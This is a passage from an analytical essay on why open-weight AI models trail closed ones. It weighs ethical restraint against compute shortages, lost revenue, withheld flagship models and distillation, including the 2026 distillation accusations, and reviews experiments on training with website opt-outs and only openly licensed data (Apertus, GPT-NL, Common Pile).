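Goedecke predicted that gpt-oss would do much better on benchmarks than on real work, and expected to know in six months. Early reports seemed to support this. On Aider Polyglot, a programming test, gpt-oss-120b scored 41.8%, against 59.1% for Kimi K2 and 56.9% for DeepSeek-R1. Those models are also open-weight, and much larger, so the gap is not evidence that openness lowered gpt-oss's score. Some of the bad impressions came from faulty setups. On Håvard Ihle's WeirdML benchmark, gpt-oss-120b scored 35.5% through one set of hosting companies and 40.2% through another.

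The models did better than Goedecke expected. Understanding AI later ranked gpt-oss third among open-weight models. Lambert's *What comes next with open models* (Interconnects, 2026) listed gpt-oss-120b among the models with a good balance of performance and price. Lambert has also suggested in Interconnects that its success may be partly due to businesses wanting small, specialised models that work with tools. Poor recall would matter less in a model that can look things up.

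OpenAI still uses gpt-oss-120b as a test model in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*, its August 2026 report on a chip it designed. But none of the nine entries in OpenAI's list of releases from 9 July to 4 November 2026 is an open-weight model.

### Whether publishing forces anything

Many developers publish weights without making the ethical choices that open release is said to force. Mowshowitz complains that neither Meta nor DeepSeek visibly considers what malicious fine-tuning could do with a model when releasing it. Moonshot's own test also supports this, since DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash kept more hacking skill than the filtered Kimi. "Forces" is therefore too strong. Publishing removes one way of preventing harm, which gives developers a reason to act earlier if they care about the harm or about being blamed for it, but those who don't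 care can publish anyway.

Some open developers make ethical choices for reasons that have little to do with openness. The Israeli company Lightricks trained its open video model LTXV-13B on material licensed from Getty Images and Shutterstock, SiliconANGLE (2025) reports. In TechRound's *New Lightricks LTXV-13B Model Generates Videos With Record Speed*, the company explains that big corporate customers want "clean models". Those customers would want the same from a closed service. When Lightricks does connect openness with ethics, it argues that creators should make ethical decisions with a broad community instead of leaving them to companies that sell closed models, as The Decoder reports of the later LTX-2. That argument is about who should decide, and users can only make decisions about a model after it has been trained.

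Caution can also make open models weaker even when developers leave the training data unchanged. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* says that OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was behind the company's closed models, including GPT-5, which came out two days later. The ethical choice here was which model to publish. That choice makes the best open-weight model weaker than the best closed one, but it doesn't mean gpt-oss would have been better if OpenAI had kept it private.

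### Whether open models are more ethical at all

The argument assumes that open developers behave better than closed ones. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, disputes this. Atkinson teaches at the University of Texas and was in-house counsel at Ai2, his main example, until January 2025. He contends that open developers often do the same potentially unlawful things as closed ones, including mass copying of copyrighted work, breaking websites' terms of service and mishandling personal data. Publishing the result doesn't make any of this lawful, and may make matters worse because the problems get built into models that anyone can use for any purpose.

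This is a serious problem for the second route. Ai2 publishes its data, so it should feel the pressure of outside scrutiny more than almost any other developer. If it still trains on contested material, scrutiny doesn't force developers to leave such material out. Atkinson also thinks openness can relieve legal pressure. The European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some transparency requirements, and Meta has argued in court that the social benefits of its open-weight models count in its favour against copyright claims. A developer might therefore publish a model hoping for more freedom in what it trains on.

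Atkinson blames competition. He says open developers could try to show that adequate models don't require cutting corners, but they measure themselves against companies that cut them. He isn't defending closed AI, and would hold both kinds of developer to the same law, with a narrow exception for non-commercial research at nonprofit institutions. Much of the conduct he describes is only potentially unlawful, because courts haven't settled many of the questions. His account fits Baack's claim in the webinar talk that open and closed developers prepare their data in similar ways. EleutherAI, for instance, built its open dataset The Pile as a copy of the one OpenAI used for GPT-3.

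Closed developers can't count on keeping their use of material hidden, either. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 with dozens of examples in which GPT-4 had reproduced significant passages from its articles, as Understanding AI recounts. *Did GPT-4o Train on O'Reilly Books?*, a study by the publisher Tim O'Reilly with Sruly Rosenblat and Ilan Strauss, tested whether GPT-4o could tell real passages from O'Reilly's books apart from paraphrases. The model could, even for passages behind a paywall, so OpenAI had probably trained on them. That remaining uncertainty is still an advantage for a closed developer, because O'Reilly could simply have searched the training data if OpenAI had published it.

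The remaining premise is that cleaner data makes a worse model. *It's All Training* (2026) gives a reason to doubt it. The researchers built SYNTH, an entirely synthetic dataset, starting from 50,000 Wikipedia articles, and trained a 600-million-parameter model on it. The same model trained on web pages could not produce valid answers without further training, and even then it scored more than ten points lower. Because the Wikipedia articles are free to share, the researchers could publish the whole dataset.

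Kimi K3.1 Pro is more than 4,000 times larger, and a small model can't hold most of what the web contains anyway. Goedecke would also expect synthetic data to produce a benchmark lead, so the lead isn't evidence against his complaint about real use. The models that wrote the synthetic text probably learned from scraped web pages. If so, the dataset still depends on copying, though its publisher didn't have to do it.

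## Other explanations: compute, money, distillation and withheld models

Most developers of open-weight models have fewer chips and less revenue than the developers of the leading closed ones. American officials and companies accuse several of them of training on closed models' answers. Companies that could afford to publish a top model often sell it instead. Any of these factors could produce a lag even if nobody had scruples about data or content.

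### Chips and chip controls

Developers need computing power, or compute, to train models and serve customers, but they use most of it for experiments to find out which training methods work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two Chinese open-weight developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, combined. OpenAI spent even more.

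A developer with a tenth of the compute can keep up if it gets ten times as much out of each chip. DeepSeek may have come close with R1, which Epoch estimates took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train, against a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's o1. But a more efficient method doesn't close the gap if the richer rival uses it too. Closed developers read the papers that open developers publish, and can hire open developers' staff with higher pay. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch concludes, from limited evidence, that developers with little compute probably can't make up the whole difference.

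American export controls make the shortage worse for Chinese developers, who can't freely buy the best Nvidia chips and whose domestic suppliers are behind. Some get around the controls by smuggling chips or renting them abroad. Epoch thinks the gap between American and Chinese models is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said the gap may be widening.

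If chips are the main cause, the lag should depend on how much compute a developer has, not on whether it publishes its weights. An open-weight developer with plenty of chips should keep up, as Meta did with Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, and a closed developer without them should fall behind. Alibaba's closed Qwen4-Max, released on 16 November 2026, gives some support for the second prediction. It scored 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work in a computer terminal, according to Alibaba's own figures reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59.6 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2. However, Qwen4-Max scored slightly higher than Opus 5.5 on a coding test, 75.7 to 74.2.

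Compute is a much weaker explanation for why American open-weight models trail. Amazon is far richer than Moonshot, but its Ergo still trails Moonshot's Kimi. Meta's recent models, which include closed ones, have also fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026).

### Earning back the cost of a free model

A developer pays for training before it earns anything, and if it publishes the weights, other companies can sell access to the model without sharing that expense. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists seven companies that offered the model through their own services on its release day, 15 October. One of them, Fireworks, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August, which Cloutier and colleagues put at twice the volume of OpenAI's API in late March.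 Competition from such hosts pushes the price towards the cost of running the model, which leaves the developer little to spend on the next one. Anthropic has no such competitors for Claude, and Cloutier and colleagues estimate that it has added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue since May 2025.

Developers have started to write licences that recover some of this money. Meta used the same $20 million threshold as Kimi K3's licence, possibly copying it, and MiniMax set one at $20 million a year for its M3 model, according to Lambert. Alibaba reportedly planned to take a share of the revenue that large commercial users earn from its next open-weight Qwen model (TechNode, *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model*, 2026). Some companies don't need this income, and those that make their money from other products may gain when models become cheap, because their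 customers then have more to spend on those products.

Lost revenue would make openness a cause of the lag for financial rather than ethical reasons, since a developer with no scruples would lose the same sales. If this explanation is right, an open developer will catch up if a government or a profitable parent company pays for the training, and one under financial pressure will close its best model without changing what it trains on.

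Paying customers also give a developer information. When programmers use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, Anthropic can learn what they use it for and where the model fails. Moonshot learns nothing from copies of Kimi that run on other people's servers. If this feedback matters much, open-weight models should look better on public tests than in daily work. Kimi K3 looked that way to Cloutier and colleagues, but tuning a model to the tests would have the same effect. Open-weight developers also run their own services, and some have other sources of data. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that Xiaomi's data on how people use its devices and ByteDance's video data are at least as good as Apple's or Google's. Feedback is a plausible but unproven advantage for closed developers.

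### Models that companies keep to themselves

If companies published only their second-best models, the best open-weight model would trail the best closed one even if every company were equally good at building models. Meta has more or less done this. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, which The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* describes as the company's first model without open weights. In August it published Glimmer, a much smaller model with 30 billion parameters that it had trained on Muse Spark's outputs. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Meta would not say whether it would publish Muse Spark 1.3.

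In October, Meta launched the closed Muse Wonder and, a few days later, the weaker Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said the company would generally keep its strongest models closed but continue to publish slightly less capable ones, according to Jiemian News' *Meta发布开源AI模型，核心尖端技术保持闭源* (2026). Kitson (2026) writes in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Wang's reasons had to do with security and performance, and contrasts the policy with a recent remark by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that it could be dangerous if competitors kept their most powerful models secret.

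Alibaba has switched more than once between withholding and releasing its top models. It kept the best models of its Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.7 generations closed while releasing smaller ones openly, and *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* takes this as a sign that it wanted revenue more than wide adoption. In August 2026 it announced that it would publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, a first for its Max line, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time*. Three months later it kept Qwen4-Max closed.

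Decisions like these can change the measured lag immediately, without anyone training a better or worse model. The ethical explanation doesn't predict such changes, or a gap between two models from the same company that follow the same rules about data. Meta hasn't published any results for Muse Wonder, so the size of its internal gap is unknown.

Ethics does affect the decision about what to publish, since "security" was one of Wang's reasons. Meta also gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because it planned to release the weights, which supports the claim that openness makes developers more cautious. But Alibaba filtered the training data for Qwen4-Max, a closed model, removing data aimed at improving attack skills and keeping data on finding and fixing software flaws. A developer may therefore do much the same filtering as Moonshot even if it doesn't publish its model.

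Emad Mostaque, who founded the company behind the open image model Stable Diffusion, expects the largest developers to withhold much more, because he thinks they will hire the smartest people and make discoveries themselves. Brian Keating, host of The INTO THE IMPOSSIBLE Podcast, introduces Mostaque's view that these companies have models they will never release in the episode *The Models They'll Never Release to the Public*. A model that helps its owner invent things may be worth more kept private than sold. Open developers could then neither match it nor learn from its answers. Epoch also raises the possibility that the leading companies will run more copies of the best models on their own AI research and pull further ahead even if the gap in compute stays the same.

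Mostaque offers no figures for this forecast about business strategy. He complains that training models on human feedback kills their creativity, turning them from "liberal arts to an accountant". He uses Claude as an example of a model that resists new ideas, so if he is right, caution has drawbacks in closed models too.

### How distillation works

Distillation is the training of one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the original version, from a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible answer. Someone who uses a closed model through an API usually gets only the text, so distillation now mostly means training on that text, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*,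 describes how this fits into the training of a modern open-weight model:

1. The developer collects prompts, on the order of a million of them. Good ones are often the hardest part to get, especially for tasks in which the model has to use software.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers. It also wants the teacher's reasoning, which closed developers generally hide, so it has to find a way around the API's intended behaviour.
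3. It trains the student to predict the teacher's text one token at a time.
4. The student then writes new answers, and the developer keeps the good ones and trains on those.
5. Finally the student practises on tasks by trial and error, with rewards for success. This is reinforcement learning.

The third step uses the same calculation as pre-training. If the prompt is x and the teacher's answer is the tokens y₁ to y_T, the developer adjusts the student's weights to minimize −Σ log p(y_t | x, y₁…y_{t−1}). This quantity is small when the student gives a high probability to each token the teacher wrote. Lambert says this training is why some Chinese models call themselves Claude.

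A developer that relies on distillation tends to stay behind. It can't collect a model's answers until it has access to the model, and by then the model's developer is working on the next one. Epoch assumes that a new training run takes about three months. Even a developer that reacts quickly has to wait for the release. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's alleged campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

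Distillation also fails to pass on all of the teacher's ability. DeepSeek used R1 to train smaller models built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition, while the student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and the one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. None of the four students that Epoch lists beat R1 on any of three tests. Reinforcement learning can make a student better than its teacher because it rewards success at the task more than resemblance to the teacher. But it needs a lot of compute, so a shortage of chips still limits this approach.

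### The 2026 dispute

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic says it traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. Defense One (2026) reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee the same month that DeepSeek was trying to distil OpenAI's models.

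In April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation, according to AP's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies* (2026). Kratsios conceded that the copies don't match the originals' full abilities, as Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* recounts, but said their makers could sell them for less. On 22 July he said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3. He also alleged that Moonshot had acquired restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand, Quartz (2026) reports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions.

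None of the three developers had publicly responded to Anthropic when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* came out in February. Moonshot has since denied distilling, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta*. DW reports that China's commerce ministry said the accusations lacked a factual basis and applied a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

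The July letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026) defends distillation as a widely used way to improve and test models, without defending the alleged conduct. It calls for targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful extraction instead of broad limits on the method. OpenAI signed the letter despite its own complaint about DeepSeek. Anthropic did not (Willison, 2026), although its February post also calls distillation legitimate when companies do it with their own models. Kratsios agrees that legitimate distillation is vital, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The disagreement is mainly about who took what and how governments should respond.

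The claim about Fable and Kimi K3 is the weakest on timing. By Cloutier and colleagues' dates, Anthropic released Fable in early June and Moonshot launched K3 in mid-July, which left about five weeks to collect answers, train on them and finish the model. Lambert thinks Fable, as a teacher model, probably had no effect on K3. Moonshot would have had more time to train on answers from earlier Claude models, since Anthropic reported Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges months before.

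### How much distillation narrows the lag

There is no agreed estimate of how much compute distillation saves. Epoch guesses that a developer would need several times as much compute without it, so distillation would narrow a tenfold gap without closing it. Epoch's evidence is patchy. Ai2's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of Ai2's method. Epoch also estimates that MiniMax may have got 100 billion tokens from Claude, while about 4 billion are enough to distil R1.

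Beren (2026) grants in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that a stronger model's answers are a good way to start teaching a student model to reason, but denies that they are the main driver of Chinese progress. Lambert thinks the effect of distillation is shrinking as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final ability, and adds that the strongest model often isn't the best teacher. Just Security argues instead that China's efficiency gains clearly did not come from engineering alone. Z.ai wasn't among the three developers that Anthropic named in February, yet it built GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open-weight models of the summer. Large-scale copying from Claude may therefore help without being necessary.

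A distilled model should be weakest where its teacher refuses to answer, which the ethical explanation doesn't predict. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this happened to Kimi K3. The model averaged 32.2% on ExploitBench, against 76.2% for the leading American models with their outer safeguards switched off. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a dataset made from Claude would contain few answers to them.

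The theory fits K3 but doesn't easily explain K3.1 Pro, which did far better on Moonshot's own hacking test three months later despite its filtered training data. If Anthropic was still blocking those answers, Moonshot must have found another way to teach the skill. It's also possible that K3 was simply bad at long, difficult tasks, such as building an attack.

### Weak safeguards and a lag at the same time

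Kimi K3 helped the British and American government testers develop attacks without refusing, but still trailed the closed models. Moonshot evidently hadn't given up much performance to make K3 refuse such requests. So a developer can fall behind without much ethical restraint, and shortages of chips and money are enough to explain why.

Restraint could add to a developer's lag even if it isn't the main cause. Suppose a lack of chips puts a developer six months behind, and careful data filtering would add another month. If we looked only at a developer that skipped the filtering, we would see a six-month lag and learn nothing about the extra month. A developer with weak safeguards against hacking may also show restraint in other ways, such as leaving copyrighted books out of its training data.

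Some of the rules developers follow probably do hold them back somewhat. Western developers are not allowed to train competing models on GPT or Claude outputs, and Sequoia's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes how the American company Thinking Machines learned from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi instead. Zuckerberg has also complained that American developers are at a disadvantage in training data, and he wants policy to reduce the barriers. Sequoia invests in AI companies and Meta builds models, so both would benefit from looser rules. Their argument might help explain why American open-weight models trail Chinese ones, but not why open-weight models trail closed ones, because Anthropic and OpenAI work under American law too.

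Moonshot tested K3.1 Pro with and without hacking data, which isolated the effect of one kind of restraint on performance. A comparison of Kimi with Claude can't isolate that effect, because their developers also differ in chips, staff, customers and much else.

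## What respecting consent and copyright costs a language model

Researchers at two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, trained otherwise identical small models with and without text from websites that opt out of AI training. Leaving out this text made almost no difference to the models' general knowledge, though it somewhat weakened their medical knowledge. The general-knowledge result goes against the argument that ethical choices make models worse. Results from larger models built under similar rules are harder to interpret, and a Dutch project with much stricter rules has done badly so far.

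### The data compliance gap

A website can publish a file called robots.txt that tells crawlers, the programs that collect web pages automatically, to stay away. A site that objects to AI training can name particular crawlers in the file, such as OpenAI's GPTBot. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many training datasets draw on, follows the version of the file in place when it visits, so if a newspaper added a ban in 2024, the archive still holds the pages it copied before then.

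Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, applied such bans retroactively to FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages. They deleted every document from sites that blocked at least one of about a dozen AI crawlers as of January 2025. This removed 8% of the tokens. The sites that lost the most documents mainly covered news, science and health, but the overall mix of topics barely changed.

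They then defined the data compliance gap. If S is a model's score on some test, then:

gap = S(trained on all the data) − S(trained on the data without opt-outs)

A positive gap means respecting opt-outs lowers performance. The two models must have the same design and amount of training, so that only the data differs. The gap also depends on the test, model size and length of training, so a result for one small model may not hold for a large one.

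The researchers measured the effect of leaving out blocked pages in two settings. In the first, they trained both models from scratch, which gives an exact answer but requires a full training run for each dataset. In the second, they continued training several copies of a model already trained on the filtered data, adding back the blocked pages on a different subject for each copy. This method is approximate, but it takes less compute and can show on which subjects filtering hurts performance. All the models had 1.5 billion parameters.

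### General knowledge and medicine

After training from scratch on 100 billion tokens, the two models performed almost equally on ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning. The model trained on all the data averaged 42.5%, and the one trained without the opt-outs averaged 42.8%. The second model's lead comes entirely from Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, where it scored 57.5% against 52.2%. On the other nine tests, it was 0.3 points behind on average.

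However, some of these tests could hardly have detected a loss. On CommonsenseQA, which offers five possible answers to each question, both models scored about 20%, no better than guessing. The model trained without opt-outs also did noticeably worse on factual questions based on tables and lists, and on factual questions altered to mislead a language model.

Fan and colleagues also tested what would happen if the whole news industry opted out. They removed 1,158 news publishers, which took away another 4% of the text, and the average score was 42.6%. Scores didn't fall even on questions about politics and recent changes in the facts. One reason is that other websites republish news, so the rule leaves in many copies of text that publishers wanted out. Before filtering, 0.354% of the documents shared a run of 50 words with a New York Times page, and after filtering 0.267% still did. Removing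 those copies too would respect publishers' wishes better but might lower scores more.

Medicine was the one subject where restoring the blocked pages clearly helped. The researchers trained a model on 100 billion tokens beyond its original 1.6 trillion. With the medical pages restored, it scored 63.0% on PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical research papers, compared with 61.4% without them. On a test of claims about health and science, it scored 46.9% instead of 44.5%. Restoring news or mathematics pages changed the PubMedQA score by only 0.2 points, so the medical gain is probably real, though it didn't appear on PubMedQA in a much shorter training run. The blocked medical sites also supplied about 10 billion tokens, against roughly 1 billion for news, so medicine may stand out partly because it lost the most text.

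Respecting opt-outs also had a benefit, since the filtered model reproduced less of the New York Times word for word. It is unclear whether filtering also reduced the model's knowledge of Times articles. The filtered model correctly answered 27.5% of 1,000 questions about them, compared with 28.9% for the unfiltered model. Fan and colleagues call this a loss of specific knowledge, while the Swiss AI Initiative, the programme behind the research, says on its website that the knowledge doesn't necessarily suffer. A difference of 14 questions is too small to show which is right, especially when guessing would get 25%.

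The experiment's main weakness is that its models are small. Larger models memorise more of their training data, and sooner, so they might gain more from the blocked pages. A 1.5-billion-parameter model is also too weak at mathematics to show whether missing mathematical text would weaken a better model.

### Apertus

The same universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre applied this rule to a much larger project, the fully open model Apertus. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team ranked websites by how much text they contribute and tried to fetch the robots.txt files of the top million English domains and the top million others. The team then went through crawls dating back to 2013 and removed the pages of every site that had opted out by January 2025. This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the rest. The team counted pages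 from sites without a robots.txt file as usable.

The Apertus team also replaced email addresses and bank account numbers with markers, removed the 5% of web documents that looked most toxic in each of nine languages, and used only permissively licensed code. During training, it excluded a random 2% or so of tokens from what the model learned to predict, which makes long passages hard to memorise.

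The first version of Apertus came out in September 2025 in two sizes, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The larger chat model scored 69.6% on the MMLU exam, while two open-weight models of about the same size, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, scored 87.5% and 86.6%. On coding and mathematics it averaged 54.4%, while they averaged over 74%. Ai2's fully open OLMo 2, with fewer than half as many parameters, beat Apertus on MMLU with 77.9%, but it was also far behind Llama and Qwen on coding and mathematics, at 56.7%. Unlike Apertus, most of the competing models had gone through reinforcement learning, which improves those skills.

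CSCS (2026), the supercomputing centre, announced version 1.5 on 24 July 2026. The team had continued training the old models on new data, again without the opt-outs. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, compare the models as they were before chat training, which is the fairest point at which to judge the data. The scores are in percent, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU:

| Model | Openness | MMLU | MMLU-Pro |
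|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Fully open | 62.9 | 38.5 |
| Marin 8B | Fully open | 62.6 | 30.9 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Fully open | 59.4 | 33.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Open-weight | 60.7 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Open-weight | 76.7 | 58.4 |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | Fully open | 67.0 | 43.8 |
| K2-V2 70B | Fully open | 70.5 | 45.4 |
| OLMo 3 32B | Fully open | 71.4 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Open-weight | 84.9 | 78.0 |

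The smaller Apertus narrowly beats Llama 3.1 8B, although Meta trained the Llama 3.1 family on copyrighted books. Apertus had the advantages of being two years newer and training on 19 trillion tokens in total, according to Swiss AI's *Apertus-v1.5-8B* model page. Still, a developer can respect opt-outs and match a model that a large company released in 2024.

The larger Apertus model scores 17.9 points below Qwen3.5 27B on MMLU, but opt-outs probably explain little of that gap. K2-V2, which is also fully open and the same size, scores 14.4 points below Qwen. In *Rewiring Democracy Now*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) know of no other developer that applies opt-outs as rigorously as the Apertus team. If K2-V2's developers don't apply them as rigorously, something else put K2-V2 far behind Qwen, and it could have held Apertus back too.

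Even the remaining 3.5-point gap between Apertus and K2-V2 could have other causes. About 40% of the first Apertus's training text was not in English, which helps on tests in other languages but leaves less English training for an English test. Xu and colleagues also suspect that the first 70-billion-parameter model learned too slowly because of a badly chosen setting. They then gave version 1.5 of that model only half the extra training they had planned, to free resources for the next project. An 8-billion-parameter model scores only 4.1 points lower on MMLU, which suggests that the larger one is underperforming for its size.

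Money matters as well. Sanders and Schneier estimate that computing for the first Apertus cost between $36 million and $100 million. That is a lot for a university project, but very little for a company like Anthropic.

People who use Apertus disagree about how much its data policy hurts performance. Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) quotes Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, who says that giving up some data "has consequences on performance". Damiano Binaghi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that builds on Apertus, expects only a slight loss of quality. A colleague of his estimates that the first Apertus was about two years behind the best American models at launch, and says catching up takes computing capacity and investment. None of them has measured the effect of the data separately.

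### GPT-NL

The Apertus team uses a web page unless the site's owner objects. The research organisation TNO, which has been developing the Dutch model GPT-NL with public partners since 2023, uses only text it has positive permission to use. This text consists of public-domain and openly licensed works, government records, and material licensed from publishers, including the archives of most major Dutch newspapers. The project takes nothing from crawls of the open web, or even from Wikipedia.

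*GPT-NL respects copyright*, a post on Wolters Kluwer's law blog, tries to work out how much this policy has hurt GPT-NL's performance. It starts from results that TNO published in late 2025 and that Edwin Rijgersberg, a former project leader on GPT-NL, later analysed. On each of four Dutch tests, at least two of GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B and Mistral Small 3.2 beat GPT-NL. None of those three models was built specifically for Dutch.

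Those comparisons are weak evidence about the effect of respecting copyright, because the models differ in so many ways. The post therefore adds Apertus 8B, whose developers also took copyright law seriously. Apertus beats GPT-NL on all four tests, which cover factual knowledge, summarising, reading comprehension and grammar. On factual knowledge it scores 41.46, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, while GPT-NL scores barely above 0.

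GPT-NL is the larger of the two models, so being too small can't explain why it did worse than Apertus. Obeying copyright law can't explain it either. European law lets developers train on text they can lawfully access unless its owner has opted out, and Apertus was trained within that rule. GPT-NL's developers chose to leave out web text that the law would have let them use.

The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, as the post says, so differences in budget or in the amount of training could also explain the results. Apertus was trained on much more text than GPT-NL. Excluding the open web leaves less text to train on, but a small computing budget can also limit how much a project uses. To separate these effects, TNO would have to retrain GPT-NL with the same computing budget and add web pages whose owners haven't objected. The GPT-NL scores are also provisional because they predate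 the final tuning, though the post says tuning is unlikely to change them much.

### Text with an open licence

A developer can follow a permission rule without negotiating with publishers by looking for works that anyone may already use, because the copyright has expired or the owner has chosen a licence that allows it. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) gathered eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources, including research papers, court decisions, American books from before 1929, wikis, computer code and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos.

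The team counted a licence as open only if it allowed commercial use and adaptation. They also rejected text written by language models, because nobody has established whether the output of a model trained on unlicensed text can carry an open licence. Apertus 1.5 is less strict about this and uses some of SYNTH, a fully synthetic dataset built from Wikipedia. Web pages needed particular care because an open licence on a page may cover only a single photograph. The team searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for licence notices, then checked the thousand largest sites by hand.

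Kandpal and colleagues tested the collection by training two 7-billion-parameter models called Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens and one on 2 trillion. They report that both are competitive with Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which Meta trained on unlicensed text with similar amounts of compute. At that scale, even a fairly strict permission rule seems to reduce performance only slightly.

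The openly licensed text appears to be good enough, but there is too little of it to match current training runs. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and developers now train small models on far more text. English text takes roughly four bytes per token, so the Common Pile holds about 2 trillion tokens, and fewer after the team removed duplicates and poor material. Apertus 1.5 8B was trained on 19 trillion. To train that long on the Common Pile, a developer would have to repeat it about ten times, and a model learns less from each repetition.

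The variety of the training text also matters. KL3M, an earlier dataset, consists almost entirely of government documents and excludes even text under the licence that Wikipedia uses. Kandpal and colleagues compared the datasets under controlled conditions and found that the Common Pile produced substantially better models than KL3M did. A lack of variety may help explain GPT-NL's poor results, because it also does without Wikipedia and there is much less openly licensed text in Dutch than in English. The comparison also suggests that developers can ask for permission and still train a model that does clearly better than guessing.

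### What to assume about sites that say nothing

Most website owners have never said whether AI developers may use their pages, so how much data a consent rule removes depends mainly on how it treats those pages. Xu and colleagues faced this problem with MINT-1T, a collection of web pages with text and images. Removing the sites known to have opted out would discard about 2% of it. Keeping only the sites whose robots.txt files the team had on record would discard about 96%, and even that rule wouldn't require explicit permission.

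Respecting opt-outs therefore does a model little harm today because few sites use them, but that may change. Fan and colleagues found in January 2025 that opt-outs removed 8% of tokens, and they cite an earlier count of 5–7% in three other web collections in April 2024. The collections differ, so this is weak evidence of a trend. *The Liabilities of Robots.txt* (2025) also reports a surge in bans on AI crawlers since November 2022, and lists 71 domains that now block all robots. The experiment with news publishers suggests that one more industry could opt out without much damage to the model, but it removed only 4% of the text and left the republished articles in place. If most sites opted out, a developer who respected those opt-outs would be nearly as short of text as one who uses only openly licensed material.

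For now, respecting opt-outs has almost no measured effect on a general-purpose model's performance and lowers a medical model's score by perhaps two points. Training only on openly licensed text slightly weakens a small English model with a 2023 training budget, and probably weakens a large one a lot. In a language with less text, excluding the open web and Wikipedia seems to hurt performance severely, though GPT-NL is a single case.

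Publishing a model causes none of these losses. Fan and colleagues note that Apple respects opt-outs when it collects data for its own models, and European rules on opt-outs apply to closed developers too. A closed developer that ignores opt-outs is harder to catch, but this evidence suggests that it gains very little general ability.

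## What image and video models show

In June 2024 Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. Users soon found that it often couldn't draw people, and many blamed the company for removing sexual images from the training data. If they were right, an ethical choice about content damaged an ability that nearly every user wants, unlike the hacking skill that Moonshot filtered out of Kimi. But nobody has established this, and a later experiment on image models and the rankings of video models give it little support.

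### Stable Diffusion 3 Medium

Stable Diffusion is a family of diffusion models. In training, the developer adds random noise to captioned pictures and the model learns to remove it. To make a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps. A text encoder, a separate network that is usually trained beforehand, turns the user's prompt into numbers that guide each step. A model trained on few pictures of something will usually draw it badly.

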